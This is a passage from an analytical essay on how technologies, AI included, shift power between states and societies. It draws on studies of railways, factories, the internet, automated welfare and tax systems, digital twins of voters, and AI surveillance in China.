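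Supervision also best explains where the effects appeared. They were strongest in the tax bureaus, where officials had the most chance to steal. In counties that became easier to reach, staff turnover fell and fewer colleagues shared a surname. After the Civil War the government employed relatively few people born in the South, whom it presumably distrusted, but it employed more of them where Washington could check on them quickly. Mastrorocco and Teso accept that faster communication may also have helped by letting head office solve problems that local staff could not.

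Hammond cites *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem* as evidence about both railways and telegraphs. An earlier version of the paper used both networks, but the 2026 version measures only travel time, so it does not directly test the telegraph's effect.

A more important limit is that the federal government was monitoring its own employees. Mastrorocco and Teso do not measure its power over citizens, or how well citizens kept up with that power. Preventing customs officers from taking bribes makes the state more capable without making it more despotic. Hammond concludes that AI will let bureaucracies see in much finer detail, but leaves open whether they will grow, since software might allow fewer staff to do the checking.

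### Factory work

Factories shifted power towards society. Sam van Noort argues in World Politics (2024) that manufacturing employment makes mass protest both more likely and more costly to suppress. (Bullock and colleagues attribute this argument to "Van Noort (2004)", but the date looks like a misprint.) Thousands of mill workers in one town can meet after a shift, while farm labourers scattered over a hundred estates have a much harder time organising. If the mill workers strike, the owners lose money from the first day, and sending in soldiers does not restart the machines.

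Van Noort tested the idea on 145 countries between 1845 and 2015. Countries tended to become more democratic as the share of workers in manufacturing rose, even after van Noort allowed for worldwide trends, permanent differences between countries, and changes in income, education and urbanisation. The link was as strong after 1945 as before. An earlier version, *Industrialization and Democracy* (2021), suggests a threshold of roughly 25% of the workforce in manufacturing. The highly developed countries of the West and East Asia democratised at about that level, and virtually no other country has reached it without eventually becoming a well-functioning democracy.

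According to van Noort's doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Political Economy of Democratization and Democratic Backsliding*, neither China nor the Soviet Union reached the level of industrialisation that Western countries, South Korea and Taiwan had before they democratised. They may therefore not be exceptions to the pattern that industrialised countries eventually become democracies. But lasting democracy can come long after industrialisation. Germany was one of the most industrial countries in the world when the Nazis took power in 1933.

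A correlation across countries cannot establish that factories caused democracy, so the thesis also examines Norway, where hydroelectric power arrived in 1892. Districts with suitable rivers then industrialised faster because of their geography, not their politics. Between 1891 and 1906, members of parliament from faster-industrialising districts tended to be more willing to extend the vote. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect, but Norway already had an elected parliament that could pass such a reform, so the result is weaker evidence of what factory workers can achieve against a dictator.

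The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) describes a study of about 150 countries in which democracy was very likely to follow when industrial workers led mass opposition to a dictatorship. Lacroix (2018) found that industrial employment reduced support for Napoleon III in the French plebiscites of 1852 to 1870, but only by a few points. Politics may also shape industry. *Regimes and industrialization* argues that autocrats are more likely to build their economies around heavy industry. But that would put more factories in autocracies, so it cannot explain why van Noort found more of them in democracies.

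Established democracies had to adjust as well. They introduced social insurance and formal collective bargaining, which Bullock and colleagues think somewhat weakened socialist movements. They also used coercion. During the First World War, the American government prosecuted the editors of *The Masses*, a socialist magazine, for conspiring to obstruct conscription.

Factory workers had power because employers and rulers needed them, and AI might take that power away by replacing them. But labour-saving machines have not always been bad for democracy. Samuels and Thomson, in *Lord, Peasant … and Tractor?*, argue that landowners had long opposed democracy because they needed to control their workers, and had less reason to oppose it once machines did more of the farm work.

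### The internet

In the Arab Spring of 2011, protesters organised online, and the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt fell within weeks. This seemed to confirm American policy-makers' long-held assumption that the internet would weaken dictators. By Hammond's account, China's leaders responded by spending more on online surveillance and other controls, and stopped a "Jasmine Revolution" in China before it could get going. In 2023 Chinese regulators also proposed user verification and security reviews for chatbots.

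It is unclear how much technology mattered in either case. Egypt's government shut down almost all of the country's internet access in late January 2011, yet President Hosni Mubarak still fell two weeks later. In China, the calls for protest might have come to nothing even without extra surveillance. The uprisings also did not reliably put countries in the corridor. Egypt's army was back in charge by 2013, and Libya and Syria descended into civil war.

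In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) found that approval of the government fell on average as 3G mobile networks, which brought broadband internet to phones, expanded in a region. They combined Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017 with maps of 3G coverage. The drop in approval occurred only where the internet was uncensored, and it was larger where the government censored newspapers and television.

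In the few least corrupt countries, the effect was reversed. Guriev and colleagues conclude that 3G helped people learn about actual corruption. After scandals such as the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, people in regions with 3G became more likely to see their governments as corrupt. In Europe, governing parties lost votes and anti-establishment populists gained them, while other opposition parties gained none.

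Of the evidence here, the study by Guriev and colleagues comes closest to testing the theory's claim that the same shock affects countries differently. However, the differences it found depended on censorship and corruption, not on how far the state was ahead of society. The study also suggests that investing in censorship made sense for China's leaders.

The internet's effect on the balance of power is less certain. Bullock and colleagues argue that the digital revolution has shifted power between state and society and that the troubles of today's democracies reflect this, citing Miller and Zissimos, *Populism and the 'Narrow Corridor' of Liberty and Justice* (2022). The 3G results are compatible with that argument, but people can lose faith in a government without becoming any better at controlling it. A populist who wins office might weaken the state or free it from the courts. Where voters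 threw out corrupt incumbents, society was holding the state to account.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

These cases suggest that a new technology can change the balance between state and society, but not in a fixed direction, and that much depends on what institutions do with it. The internet hurt governments that left it uncensored and had corruption to hide. Factory workers became a force that democracies could accommodate with pensions and bargaining rights.

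None of these studies measured state capacity and society's power together, so none shows a technology pushing a country out of the corridor. The sample is also biased, since scholars write about printing and railways because they were important and pay less attention to inventions that had little effect on politics. History therefore makes it plausible that AI could upset the balance, but Hammond's claim that it will do so at least as much as printing has to be justified by what AI can do.

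AI is moving faster than earlier technologies did. The share of American counties with federal staff stayed at around 15% until 1859, some thirty years after the first railways, and democracies had decades to respond to the factory. The length of the tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling every few months. If institutions still need decades to adapt, Hammond's fear of a mismatch is reasonable. But Bullock and colleagues warn that people tend to overestimate a technology's effects in the short run. Speed also does not necessarily favour society over the state. China tightened its internet controls quickly, and a government that does not have to consult a parliament or answer to courts may adapt to AI sooner than one that does.

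AI differs most from earlier technologies in its ability to act. A press could copy a pamphlet, but somebody had to write it and others had to take to the streets. Factory machines needed operators. Railways helped Washington check on its customs officers, but it still had to employ them. Until now, governments and their opponents have needed many people to cooperate, and those people could refuse. AI agents can carry out whole tasks themselves, and Bullock and colleagues imagine organisations that use hundreds or thousands of them, as well as coups planned with their help.

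## What changes when AI does the work of government officials?

A government acts largely through small decisions by its staff, such as whether a late form has a good excuse or whether an ill claimant could still work. Until recently, software could make only the simplest of these. Bullock and colleagues ask what happens when AI agents can make nearly all of them. They look at individual decisions, how agencies are organized, and how voters tell agencies what to do. They think automation could make government faster, fairer and more responsive, but could also let very few people control it.

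### The single decision

Discretion is an official's freedom to decide what the rules leave open. For example, a benefits rule may withhold a month's payment from anyone who misses an interview without "good cause", and an official has to decide whether a broken-down bus counts. Legislators leave such gaps because they cannot foresee every case. The gaps let officials be merciful, but also lazy or prejudiced.

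Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019) coined the term "artificial discretion" for software that takes over some of the choices officials make. The software can simplify data, for instance by summarising a medical file, support an official's decision, for instance with a risk score, or decide alone. Scholars advised giving the narrow AI of the time full autonomy only where decisions were clear, repeatable and fairly simple.

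An "artificial bureaucrat", a term from Bullock and Kim (2020), is an AI agent that fills a whole role in an organisation and exercises judgment in complex cases. Bullock and colleagues think AGI would make such agents the default. It would match skilled officials on quality and beat them on cost and scale, so "good governance would essentially demand" automation. They imagine an AI policy analyst that sends one sub-agent to review licensing rules, another to check case law and another to contact outside parties, then gives a human administrator a recommendation to approve or reject. Officials would mostly supervise, though people might still conduct sensitive diplomacy and make home visits for welfare claims.

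American tax audits show what cruder automation does. The Earned Income Tax Credit pays about $65 billion a year to more than 25 million working people on low incomes, according to Kemker's *Do Black Taxpayers Matter?* (2024). Its eligibility rules are complicated, so errors are common, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits claimants heavily. Bullock and colleagues explain that IRS software opens these cases automatically and targets credit claims because the returns are simple enough for fixed rules. Most audits happen by post. The IRS often freezes the refund in the meantime and generally rejects the claim if the taxpayer does not reply in time. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* points out that eligible people can lose the money simply because they cannot navigate the process.

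In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for 2014. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, but this explains only part of the gap, because Black claimants were still 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants.

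Bullock and colleagues partly blame "dumb" software for this. They expect a more capable system to detect unusual circumstances and handle the complicated returns of the rich. But Elzayn and colleagues found that much of the problem lay in what officials had set the software to find. Using nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, they simulated other ways of selecting credit claimants for audit. A model designed to find wrongly claimed credits, the stated aim of the main IRS program, picked Black claimants more often than others, while a model designed to find the most unpaid tax of any kind picked them less often. The largest under-reporters had hidden so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and they were disproportionately not Black.

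A far more capable system with the same instructions would therefore leave much of the disparity in place, although the simulations suggested that a better predictive model might reduce it somewhat without missing many wrongly claimed credits. AI could help more by making it cheaper to audit business income, which now costs more per audit than asking for proof about a child. Officials would then have less reason to concentrate on the poor, but they would still have to decide to shift audits away from them.

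### The shape of the agency

In *Economy and Society* (1921), the sociologist Max Weber described an ideal type of bureaucracy, a pure form to compare real ones with. Each office has defined powers and a place in a hierarchy. Its officials are trained, work full-time, keep written records and follow rules that anyone could learn. Herbert Simon later analysed organisations as ways of making decisions despite people's "bounded rationality". People can compare only a few options, forget things and have limited time for each case, so an agency has to split its work among many officials.

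AGI would loosen those limits. Bullock and colleagues suggest that AI agents could fill the posts in Weber's hierarchy and work faster and more consistently than people. Alternatively, one large system could replace the hierarchy, copying itself to handle cases in parallel and sharing information among the copies.

Governments were moving towards a single system for deciding cases long before modern AI. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described the change in *From street-level to system-level bureaucracies* (2002). In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet the public and decide case by case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but a computer program guides their decisions. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles the case from start to finish. For example, a camera photographs a speeding car, a computer finds the owner from the number plate, and a fine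 arrives in the post. The remaining staff mostly build the system, manage it or deal with complaints.

When an agency automates its decisions, discretion moves to the people who design the software. They must decide, for example, how the program treats a car whose owner reported it stolen the day after the offence, and their choice applies to every driver in the country. Street-level officials still do child protection and policing partly because fixed rules cannot handle that work, but AGI might be able to.

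Automation tends to centralise control. A minister who wants 5,000 caseworkers to be stricter has to work through managers, training courses and the caseworkers' own sense of fairness. If software decides the cases, the minister can make the same change with an update. Bullock and colleagues warn that a few people will end up making the decisions unless governments deliberately build in decentralised control. They consider that concentration of power incompatible with a free society.

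Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, showed the danger with very simple software. It compared the income welfare recipients reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If a recipient did not supply payslips, the software divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight. If a student claimed benefits for half a year, then found a job and earned A$26,000 in the other half, the software would average this to A$1,000 for every fortnight, and the student would appear to have hidden earnings while on benefits.

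Officials had used averaging before, but with more checking by hand. Automation raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was probably unlawful, and in 2019 the government conceded this in court. By then it had claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

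Software was only partly to blame for the Dutch childcare benefits affair. The tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and often demanded back everything they had received, sometimes over a missing signature. From 2013 a risk model helped choose which applications staff would examine, and it gave applicants a higher risk score if they did not have Dutch nationality. But officials demanded full repayment because of how they read the law, and the highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019. Human review did little for the parents, partly because staff did not know why the model had flagged an application. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

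When uniform software harms people, a flaw exposed in one case can help all of them. Australia's Robodebt scheme used the same formula for everyone, so the government's concession in one woman's case undermined the whole scheme. The private prejudices of five thousand caseworkers would be much harder to expose.

### Who answers for an automated decision?

A claimant who loses a benefit needs to know why and who can put it right. Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to respond well to changing circumstances, but are less sure about transparency and accountability. Researchers can try to interpret a model's inner workings or have it write out its reasoning, but neither method reliably reveals why the model produced an answer. An agency can answer for its AI agents much as it does for its staff, but it cannot punish an AI agent. If many agencies use the same underlying model, one fault could cause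 harm in all of them before any local overseer notices the pattern.

The usual remedy is human approval. In a summary for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Bullock proposes that algorithms explain their recommendations to an official, who must formally approve any high-stakes outcome. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, doubt that a formal human presence is enough. They argue for a "non-delegable core" of decisions for which a person must remain answerable, however accurate the software becomes.

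Real oversight also takes staff. An official who has to approve 500 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after budget cuts (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas would instead give AI agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection disagreed, comparing the situation to giving a child a gun, where the adult remains responsible.

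American agencies must document testing, impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for AI uses they classify as high-impact. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 such uses in 2025 and found that more than 85% of those in operation lacked some of the required information. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet the minimum requirements, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*, so some may have met them since.

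The definition of high-impact AI has narrowed. The Biden administration covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the Trump administration covers only AI that is "the principal basis" for one. Brookings found that agencies had downgraded 32 uses, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department, and that they gave the new wording as the reason in more than half of the cases. In an August 2026 memo, the government's personnel office advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The Dutch affair is a good argument for the older wording. A risk score determined whom officials would investigate, but an official made the final decision, so under the new wording the model might well have escaped the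 stricter rules.

Appeals also depend on records. *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026) describes new guidance that requires agencies to work out which AI material to keep. If an agency discards the exchange that led to a refusal, the claimant may have no record of the reasoning to contest.

### What governments have gained so far

The US government's 2025 inventory lists 3,611 AI uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase at 105% in a year, while Brookings, which starts from a higher figure for 2024, puts it at 69%. Neither percentage measures adoption well. Some of the growth comes from better reporting and some from NASA, whose entries rose from about 18 to 425, according to FedScoop. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*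 (2026) reports that only 1,818 of the uses had reached a pilot or full operation. Bullock and colleagues found that an earlier inventory contained mostly tools for processing data and supporting decisions, and no agents doing varied and complex work by themselves.

Britain publishes much less. The government had posted only 33 records of its algorithmic tools by January 2025, and the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee complained about the slow progress.

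AI office assistants appear to save some time. In a British trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot and estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. A US State Department official gives a similar estimate of two hours a week for the department's own chatbot, according to Will. Both figures rely on estimates instead of measured output. The UK Department for Business and Trade evaluated Copilot separately and found that staff wrote some documents faster but did worse at data analysis in Excel. It found no evidence of higher productivity overall.

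The best-designed test of a model for law enforcement is the study of fraudulent firms in an Indian state that Bullock and colleagues cite. In *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained the model on several years of tax returns. They left a random group of suspicious firms uninspected, which let them measure what the inspections achieved. The inspections did not significantly increase the number of bogus registrations the tax department cancelled or the tax it recovered.

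Barwahwala and colleagues blame both the department's poor follow-up and selection bias. Selection bias is common when a department trains a model on its own past cases, because the model may mostly find offenders the department would have caught anyway.

Results at the US Environmental Protection Agency look better. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* describes a national field test in which a model chose sites for hazardous-waste inspections. Inspectors found severe violations 79% more often at these sites than at those the agency chose itself. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* gives the increase as 82% and adds that the agency extended the method nationwide. But the Indian model also passed a similar test of finding violations, and the US test does not establish how often the agency then made companies clean up. It is also uncertain whether inspectors will follow a model's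 advice, and researchers have proposed a randomised trial on air pollution to find out.

If AI agents could flag suspect firms and also issue notices, chase replies and cancel registrations, correct flags might reliably lead to action. That would greatly increase state capacity, but it would also remove the delays that now give wrongly accused firms time to object.

### Digital twins and AI-assisted deliberation

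Governments learn what voters want from elections only every few years, and only roughly. Some researchers hope that digital twins, AI models that imitate individual citizens, could state those citizens' preferences, or even vote on their behalf, on many more questions. Bullock and colleagues suggest that if a twin represented someone correctly in 99% of cases, it would seem reasonable to let it stand in when the person lacked time or knowledge. Elected representatives might then spend more time overseeing the system than speaking for constituents.

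In experiments, language models have predicted people's policy choices with far less than 99% accuracy. Gudiño-Rosero, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, asked Brazilians to choose between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes in the 2022 presidential election. Models trained on some of the answers predicted the others correctly 69% to 76% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The predictions were more accurate for liberals and graduates than for other people.

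More information about each person helps. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) built digital twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. The twins matched participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. But *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins based on hundreds of each person's earlier answers, and the correlation between twins and their humans averaged only about 0.2 across 19 new studies. Twins seem to do much better on standard survey questions than on unfamiliar ones, and new legislation often raises unfamiliar questions.

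Errors matter less if they cancel out. *Generative AI Voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) simulated more than 50,000 voters and found that the models were fairly consistent on simple ballots but much less so on complex ones. Voting rules designed for proportional results reduced the harm from the models' biases. Yet even a 99% success rate could still produce the wrong result in a close vote if the errors leaned one way. A proposal with 50.5% support would lose if a shared bias made 1% of all voters' AI twins wrongly switch from yes to no.

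A shared bias could also be deliberate. Bullock and colleagues imagine an AGI system that drafts proposals, ranks them and collects responses from the twins. Whoever controlled such a system would control both the proposals put to the twins and the responses that came back. In the corridor's terms, the state would have absorbed one of the means by which society restrains it. Letting citizens own their twins would help, but citizens can still be influenced. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

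Bullock and colleagues' last worry is that people who hand their vote to a proxy may lose dignity by giving up a meaningful part in governing themselves. A defender of twins could reply that most citizens have no say on most legislation, so they would lose little. But people often form their opinions by arguing with others, and a twin built from last year's answers cannot show what its owner would have concluded after a good argument.

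AI-assisted deliberation avoids this problem because people still do the thinking. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote down their views on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafted several possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and put forward the likely winner. The members then criticised it, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points.

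The participants never talked to each other directly, though, and agreeing on a paragraph is very different from making a law. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, lists thirteen ways AI could help citizens take part in politics, from comparing election platforms to drafting bills and choosing projects for a local budget. But Reber complains that most existing tools reflect an engineer's idea of democracy and amount to improved surveys. Citizens using them give short, separate answers instead of working out a proposal together, which is harder and more valuable.

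### Does better administration keep a state in the corridor?

Competent administration can help a free country stay free. A tax office that catches fraud or a benefits office that pays on time could interrupt the cycle in which poor services and shrinking public support make each other worse.

In the corridor model, though, extra state capacity is dangerous where the state is already stronger than society, unless society gains capacity too. Engin and colleagues call the ability to govern without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency", and faster processing does not prevent it. AI could also help society. A claimant could ask a model to find the mistake in a refusal letter and draft an appeal, and a welfare charity could search thousands of refusals for a pattern. But people outside government can check only the information they can see. Elzayn and colleagues exposed the gap in tax audits because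 the IRS gave them its data, which officials could have refused to do.

Robodebt and the Dutch affair suggest that society can still correct an automated state, since lawyers, journalists and opposition politicians eventually forced both governments to back down, though it took years. A more capable system could do far more damage in that time, and there would be fewer employees who might refuse to carry out an unlawful policy or tell a newspaper about it. Oversight would have to speed up along with administration. So far, US agencies have deployed high-impact AI faster than they have documented its risks.

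## Could AI surveillance make the state too strong?

Surveillance can strengthen a state and weaken its society at the same time. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, extra state capacity alone cannot push the most secure democracies out of the corridor, but making it much harder for people to organise could. If the police can read a protest group's messages and learn its members' names within an hour, few people will want to join.

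### From records to enforcement

Most of the data a surveillance state would need already exist. Phones log where their owners go, banks keep payment records, roadside cameras photograph number plates, and online companies store what people write and buy. Governments collect some of this themselves and can demand or buy much of the rest.

Until recently, states did not have enough people to read all the data they collected. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, gives the example of the US National Security Agency, whose mass data collection Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The agency gathered far more than it could analyse in real time. It spent billions of dollars, but the only success it could point to in Congress was finding one $8,500 payment to al-Shabab, a Somali terrorist group. Ball also cites London, where cameras are everywhere but almost nobody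 watches the footage, even when a victim of bicycle theft wants them to.

AI can do the watching and reading that surveillance requires. Bullock and colleagues describe a model that analyses camera feeds continuously, whereas today an officer looks at a recording after somebody reports a crime. A model can also combine records that reveal little separately. For example, a tax office could get a good idea of a cash-paid plumber's income by combining records of the plumber's van journeys, customer messages and copper pipe purchases. Bullock and colleagues expect cheaper monitoring to make governments enforce existing rules more strictly and watch activities they used to leave alone.

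A rough calculation shows how much labour mass surveillance required before AI could do the reading. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16.4 million people, or one for every 180, and roughly 189,000 informers. Suppose each East German had produced 10,000 words of messages, searches and other records a day. An officer reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day could have covered 12 people. Covering everyone would have taken about 1.4 million readers, 15 times the Stasi's full-time staff.

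AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. By 2025, Google and OpenAI were selling access to small models that could read a million tokens for about 10 cents. At that price, reading 10,000 words a day from each person would cost about 49 cents per person per year, or $8 million a year for a country the size of East Germany. A model fifty times as expensive would cost about $400 million a year. Employing 91,000 people at an assumed $50,000 each would cost $4.6 billion a year.

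The comparison favors AI because Stasi officers also recruited informers, searched flats and interrogated people, and because the calculation leaves out the cost of transcribing speech and acting on what the model finds. Still, unlike the Stasi, a government with these models would not have to choose whom to investigate closely.

People can also use AI to hide from the state. Bullock and colleagues foresee a "legibility arms race", in which AI helps people create false identities or financial structures too intricate for ordinary analysis. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might also generate more activity than a state could follow. Digital technology has already helped both the state and those hiding from it. Electronic payments helped suppress black markets in countries such as India, while cryptocurrencies created new ways to launder money. But a criminal network has good reason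 to pay for concealment, while most people just want a phone and a bank account that work. Unless privacy technologies become equally convenient, the state may be able to monitor ordinary citizens much more easily than the people it most wants to catch.

### Why the law depends on leniency

Bullock and colleagues warn of "perfect enforcement", in which the state consistently punishes even minor offences that it used to overlook. Their example is the 2022 recall of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, which let cars roll through stop signs. Human drivers often do this at empty junctions. It is illegal, but police officers can judge when it matters.

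Tesla programmed its cars to roll through stop signs, although Bullock and colleagues write that the software picked up the habit from human driving data. The feature let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles an hour if, among other conditions, it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The recall covered nearly 54,000 cars, and Tesla switched the feature off with a software update. The case still illustrates the legal problem, because regulators could easily stop a company that had written rolling stops into its code, though they could never have stopped millions of drivers from making them.

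Legislators often set penalties expecting most offenders to escape. Suppose the fine for a rolling stop is $200 and the police catch one in 500. A driver who does it twice a day would pay about $292 a year on average. With perfect enforcement, the driver would pay $146,000. Legislators could lower the fine, but they would have to make similar corrections throughout the law, and they would still not foresee every case that deserves an exception, such as a driver rushing a child to hospital.

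Leniency also gives societies room to change their minds. Sex between men was a crime in England and Wales until 1967. If the police could have detected every offence, far fewer gay men could have lived openly enough to change anyone's opinion, and the campaign for reform would have been much harder to organise.

The best argument for strict enforcement is that leniency is often unfair. An officer may let off a well-dressed driver and fine a teenager, while a camera treats them the same. Bullock and colleagues add that automated enforcement could expose outdated laws and force legislatures to fix them. That is most likely if the state punishes everybody, because a government that fined every driver $146,000 would lose the next election. But it might stay in power for a long time if it could detect every offence and punished only its critics. Selective enforcement is therefore the greater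 danger to liberty, and perfect detection makes it easier.

### Why free societies might choose surveillance

Voters might ask for more surveillance out of fear. In the first essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond applies what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the minority rule, by which a small, inflexible group sets the rules for everyone. For example, many shared spaces ban peanuts even though fewer than 2% of Americans are allergic to them.

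Hammond's main example is terrorism. On September 11, 2001, 19 men killed nearly 3,000 people. Letters containing anthrax then killed five more, and Richard Reid tried to light a bomb in his shoe during a flight. The United States responded with the Patriot Act, new surveillance programmes and much tighter security at airports and borders. Hammond expects dangerous misuse of AI to be rare, like terrorism. But if AI lets a lone attacker do great harm anywhere, parks and small businesses may start to operate like airports, each "a surveillance state in miniature", and in the extreme case this spread of surveillance leads to the AI Leviathan.

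Hammond concedes that "we over-reacted" to the attacks. By one estimate, fear of flying led to 1,600 extra road deaths in the following year. The minority rule therefore describes how frightened societies tend to act, but it is not a good argument for acting that way.

Societies can also reverse such measures. Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, and in 2025 American airports stopped making passengers take off their shoes, nearly two decades after the rule became general. But AI could weaken the pressure to reverse such measures. Hammond imagines a camera that checks each traveller's face, body language and social media posts as they walk into the terminal. People complain about taking off their shoes, but they may not notice a camera. Xu (2023) similarly concluded that digital surveillance in China is so unintrusive that it can spread quickly without much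 resistance.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more radical argument for surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, the world has limited ability to prevent crimes, limited global governance, and people with very diverse motives.

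Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide. Punishing them afterwards would be useless, so the police would have to stop every one in advance. Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and alerts a human officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can send help or the police. Bostrom does not recommend building this system now and warns that it could make totalitarian rule easier.

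If a technology let almost anyone destroy a city, some version of Bostrom's argument for universal monitoring would be hard to reject. But nobody has yet discovered one, and many governments would abuse such a system immediately. Bostrom could reply that it might be too late to build the system after the discovery. However, a would-be dictator could also use a system kept ready for an emergency.

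Monitoring would also have to work everywhere, since any country that refused could shelter attackers. Worldwide monitoring would require a powerful global authority and leave dissidents with nowhere to flee. Controlling scarce ingredients would be less drastic. Governments guard enriched uranium without watching every physicist, and companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. The ingredients for Bostrom's imaginary bomb are in every home, so this approach wouldn't stop it, but real threats may be easier to control. The hypothesis therefore supports looking for such controls early much more strongly than it supports monitoring everyone.

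### What surveillance has done in China

China is the best place to test whether AI surveillance prevents people from organising. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of local unrest with police purchases of facial-recognition AI. In the quarter after unrest in a prefecture, the police there bought more of this AI and more high-resolution cameras. They later hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits went into desk jobs.

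Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so counting later protests would not show whether the purchases worked. Beraja and colleagues used local weather instead. When there was unrest elsewhere in China, conditions such as rain and thunder affected whether it also broke out in a given prefecture. The researchers tested whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect where the police already owned more AI.

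An increase of one standard deviation in the stock of police AI cut the weather's effect on unrest by a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and cameras together cut it by about half. Cameras alone made no difference. Neither did AI bought by other government departments, which suggests that the police technology itself reduced unrest, rather than better local government in places quick to adopt new technology.

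The study has limits. The basic estimate of the one-quarter reduction is statistically significant only by a loose standard, though it meets a stricter one when all the controls are included. Prefectures did not acquire AI at random. The unrest data come from a database of news reports, so censorship could have affected them, although the results were similar for types of unrest that censors might treat differently. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

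They also found that repression helped the industry. Two years after winning a first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten (49%) more software products, many of them for commercial customers. Rulers who buy AI to control protest may therefore be able to buy better AI later.

More recent research gives human agents a larger role. *Under Watchful Eyes*, from the Social Science Research Council, describes local agents in China who patrol neighbourhoods and settle complaints, and who lose performance points if a dispute becomes a protest. More agents made complaints less likely to turn into unrest, but more cameras did not. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), from the Population Studies and Training Center, summarises Han Zhang's related argument that information cannot stop a protest unless local police and neighbourhood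 workers act on it. Rulers have had little way of knowing whether these officials act, but AI could change that by monitoring them too.

The August 2026 conference paper *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* offers an explanation for the conflicting results. Visible cameras make people behave more carefully in front of them, whereas algorithms identify particular people so that the authorities can intervene. This fits the finding by Beraja and colleagues that cameras worked only when combined with AI.

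Surveillance also changes behaviour before anyone is arrested, though perhaps only for a while. Xu found, using an experiment, a national survey and the aftermath of a 2015 explosion in Tianjin, that digital surveillance suppresses political participation. In *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) studied two pilot projects that coincided with national surveys. They found that monitoring made people more compliant in everyday life, but the effect faded as people got used to being monitored and reconsidered the risk of disobeying. In *State surveillance and collective dissent*, Nandong uses a theoretical model to show that surveillance can stimulate dissent by giving citizens an opportunity to coordinate.

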